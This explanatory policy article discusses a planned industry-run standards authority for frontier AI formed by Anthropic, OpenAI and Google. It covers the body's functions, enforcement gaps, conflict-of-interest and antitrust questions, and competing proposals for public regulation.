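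Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been meeting as a working group since July. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks began before 12 September, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google. On 24 September The Information reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight.

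### What the Authority would do

Li lists four planned functions for the Authority. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and accredit auditors.

Turning old promises into precise standards could be useful even without the power to punish companies. The White House commitments were so vague that Wang and colleagues had trouble scoring them, and the Seoul commitments let each company choose its own thresholds for intolerable risk. Common definitions would at least let outsiders see which companies had fallen short. Accredited auditors could also help, provided they can see a company's internal tests and publish what they find.

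The companies have changed or left open much of what Hassabis proposed.

| | Hassabis's proposal, July | The Authority, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Federal oversight | Yes | No |
| Membership | Voluntary review at first, later a condition of release in the US | Undecided |
| Tests models itself | Yes, with government agencies | Undecided |
| Power to keep a model off the market | Yes, once review is mandatory | None announced |
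| Models anyone can download | Covered if at the frontier | Probably not in the first round of assessments |
| Coordinated slowdown | Possible | Not among the reported functions |

The biggest gap in the plan is enforcement. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, found that reports of the plan described no enforcement powers. The three founders could sign contracts that let the Authority inspect and fine them, but the Authority could not bind a company that refused to sign.

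The working group has also not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, already does some of this work, but some members think it lacks the resources for increasingly complex tests. CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and the administration had already replaced its original choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. Some members want the Authority to run tests in addition to CAISI's. If the two bodies test the same model and reach different results, someone will have to decide which result counts.

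Meta and many developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not expected to face the first round of assessments. They might later, if their models become capable enough. The Authority would write the benchmarks used to decide this, so its founders could strongly influence which of their competitors' models must be assessed.

The group has discussed possible leaders from both political parties, including Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Cailian Press reports that the companies have approached Sriram Krishnan, who advised the White House on AI until June, about becoming chief executive. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded the testing group METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano knows the subject well, but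 his board seat would make it harder to present him as independent of the founders. Some of the people under discussion had not yet been contacted.

### The case for an industry regulator

Supporters mainly argue that government moves too slowly and pays too little. Frontier AI runs on "a different clock" from ordinary federal rulemaking, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, and doubts that Congress would let a civil servant earn that much. A private body could pay such salaries from fees on the industry. Congress has supported similar bodies in other technical fields, including futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

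Another reason to act early is that some harm can't be undone. An earlier article in Lawfare argued that the most dangerous models have to be checked before release, because courts may not rule until after the damage is done. But this argument supports advance testing in general, which a public agency could also do.

Thomas also argues that a private board whose members serve long, overlapping terms would be harder for a president to control than a public regulator. The president can now dismiss the heads of supposedly independent agencies at will, so any public regulator of AI would answer to whoever holds the White House. The turnover at CAISI gives this argument some support.

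Thomas expects members to favour enforcement because each developer would like to see its rivals inspected. That incentive works when a rule burdens some companies more than others, but not when they all gain from the same lapse, as the Nasdaq dealers did in the 1990s.

Most of these arguments are for a body with a public supervisor. In Thomas's design, membership is compulsory and the rules are binding. The supervisor can demand a rule on a subject by a deadline, and write its own if the industry's version is inadequate. Thomas expects a self-regulator without that threat to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. The Authority would still have the high salaries and the expertise, but not the pressure that is supposed to make it use that expertise.

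The developers' Authority could start as a private body and come under closer government control later, as the brokers' self-regulators did. The SEC's control over those bodies was once much looser. The Cato Institute describes how Congress strengthened it in 1975, after experience had shown gaps in their work. However, the brokers' association had a law behind it from the beginning.

### Would it be strict with the companies that pay for it?

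FINRA's critics doubt that it is strict enough, even with the SEC behind it. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA can also label high-risk firms as "restricted". It used the label on no firm in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises lawyers in securities cases, so it has an interest in finding fault, but it based its count on public records.

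Funding the Authority could give its members even more influence over it. FINRA has so many member firms that few could damage it by leaving. If three developers paid equal shares of the Authority's budget, it would lose a third of its income if one resigned. Thomas would avoid this with a levy on companies that sell computing power. The levy would need a law, and the companies would pass the cost on to all their customers, including people who run foreign or open-weight models on American computers.

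In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare developers that pay their own evaluators with banks that paid credit-rating agencies to grade their bonds, a system that lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They propose splitting the work in three. The people who define "safe" and "tested" would take no money from AI companies. Industry would pay for shared testing equipment and software. Institutions with a record of serving the public, such as the research organisation RAND, would carry out the evaluations.

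The separation would remove an obvious conflict of interest, but someone would have to find neutral funding. The proposal also depends on access to models. An evaluator that sees a model only when its developer agrees can lose that access after a bad report. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore tie funding and access together in multiyear agreements that also cover internal models, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

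Their advice on measurement is more doubtful. They point out that a certificate for one model at one moment soon goes out of date, and recommend certifying a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring instead. The chemical industry's audits took a similar approach, with no discernible effect on emissions. Continuous monitoring might avoid this problem if it recorded how models behave.

Security is another difficulty that FINRA never faced. A body with early access to every leading developer's models would be an obvious target for spies, and some of its results would be too dangerous to publish. Nguyen and colleagues propose publishing ratings, giving confidential findings to the developer, and giving classified details to the government. They want the rules set before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more and more without a limit.

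FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Thomas wants a similar independent majority for AI, but would require each new independent governor to win a majority of both groups. With FINRA's numbers, a candidate would need seven votes from public governors and six from industry, so five industry governors could block anyone they thought too strict. Thomas accepts this because independent governors need the industry's respect to do the job, but the rule would still give companies a good deal of control over who supervises them.

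### Competitors outside the founding group

The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who was writing them. A standard can help established companies by raising their rivals' costs, even if it also raises their own.

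If testing and certifying a model cost $20 million, it would add 2 per cent to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to develop, but double the cost of one that took $20 million. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that large developers already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for such a process.

Hassabis replies that models below the frontier would be exempt. Thomas adds that taking part would cost little compared with building a frontier model. Both answers are good as long as the threshold for exemption reflects how dangerous models are. But the companies covered would have a reason to move the threshold whenever that hurt a competitor, so Thomas would let the public supervisor set it. It would initially cover models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, a level that only a handful on the market exceed. Because this measures the computation used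 in training rather than what a model can do, Thomas wants a capability test to replace it later.

Open-weight models are harder to include. Their developers may not earn enough from American users to justify paying for a certificate. Thomas would put the duty on businesses that offer the model to others. These businesses could use only models on a public register and would have to declare that they had not weakened the safeguards. That would cover most corporate use, but not people who download the model at home. Hassabis told Axios in July that dangerous cyber capabilities could appear in open-weight models within 18 months, so their probable absence from the first round is a serious gap.

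Companies outside the founding group can help write standards elsewhere. In June, the committee drafting a formal standard for managing frontier AI risk invited industry, government, academics and civil society to take part (ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026)). In August, an alliance with more than 120 members proposed its own guidelines, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). These efforts weaken the charge that three companies control the rules, but they let a developer choose the standard that suits it best.

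### What antitrust law lets rivals agree on

The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal almost regardless of the reasons for them. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

Most of the Authority's reported functions belong in the more lenient group. Competitors may usually work together on a test method, publish a technical standard or accredit auditors, especially if outsiders can take part and nobody has to follow the result. The legal risk is greater when they use the process to exclude a rival. In 1980 makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of an influential private safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote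 the code, and the proposal to allow plastic pipe lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to give this campaign immunity from antitrust law. AI developers would take a similar risk if they wrote a standard to suit their own models, or agreed to cut off suppliers that served an uncertified competitor.

An agreement on pace is much riskier. If three developers each planned to release a better model in March but agreed to wait until June, their customers would lose three months of competition, however the companies used the time. The developers would say that the delay makes the models safer, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers' society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe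 structures. The court held that a group cannot defend such a ban by claiming that competition itself is dangerous, and only Congress can make that exception.

A narrower agreement would probably have a better chance. If the companies agreed not to release a model until it passed a particular safety test, a company whose model passed early could release it early, so the companies would still compete. A fixed release date or a shared limit on training would remove that competition.

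Antitrust law lets a company slow down by itself. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A developer may also say in public that everyone should slow down, but it may not agree to delay in exchange for a rival doing the same. Competitors can jointly ask the government to slow them all down, because the courts generally protect joint lobbying even when the resulting law would limit competition.

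Companies can use cooperation on safety as a cover for delay. In 1969 the US government sued the large American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing the equipment rather than compete to install it. The companies settled without admitting this. An antitrust exemption for AI safety would need to bar developers from agreeing to delay expensive safeguards.

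Thomas suggests two ways to protect legitimate cooperation. Congress could pass an antitrust exception for safety, or the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement that is exempt from antitrust liability. Both need the government. The most ambitious part of Hassabis's proposal is a coordinated slowdown, and because the companies have gone ahead alone, it is now also the hardest part to carry out.

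### Private certifiers with legal privileges

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, proposed another way to combine private expertise with public authority in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license private bodies to certify developers that chose to take part. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm its customers cause by misusing its models.

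Legal protection would make membership more valuable, but the Authority cannot offer it. A developer that expected such lawsuits to cost it $50 million a year would accept a good deal of inspection to keep its certificate. A body that can only withdraw its approval has much less leverage over developers.

However, the bargain would make it harder for people harmed by misuse to win compensation from the developer. Competing certifiers might also attract business by being lenient. Ball answers that the government could withdraw a careless certifier's licence, so the proposal depends on officials who can recognise poor certification.

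### The case for a public regulator

In the summer of 2026 Amodei called for a government agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, with the power to block model releases from the agency's first day. Hassabis would begin with voluntary reviews, and Altman favours an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary system, according to Kahn, but wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise plan for making the system mandatory.

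Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) calls for legislation that would cover development as well as release. Frontier developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories, and the government could block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". The rules would also bind Anthropic, but large companies can usually afford compliance more easily than small ones, so the objection applies to public regulation as well as to the Authority.

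The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects to letting developers define safety at all. Its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that companies that might benefit from weak oversight should not write their own rules, and cites developers' retreats from earlier safety commitments. The group's blueprint for a federal regulator would still base standards partly on industry practice, along with government analysis and independent research, and would not allow them to fall below a level already set. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

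Three proposals in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate models and block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which would give developers a lawful way to slow down together.

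None of the three was law in early December, and any of them would probably need the signature of President Trump, who has dismissed warnings about AI's dangers as "hoaxes". Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if that happened in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028, more than a year after the companies hope to open their Authority.
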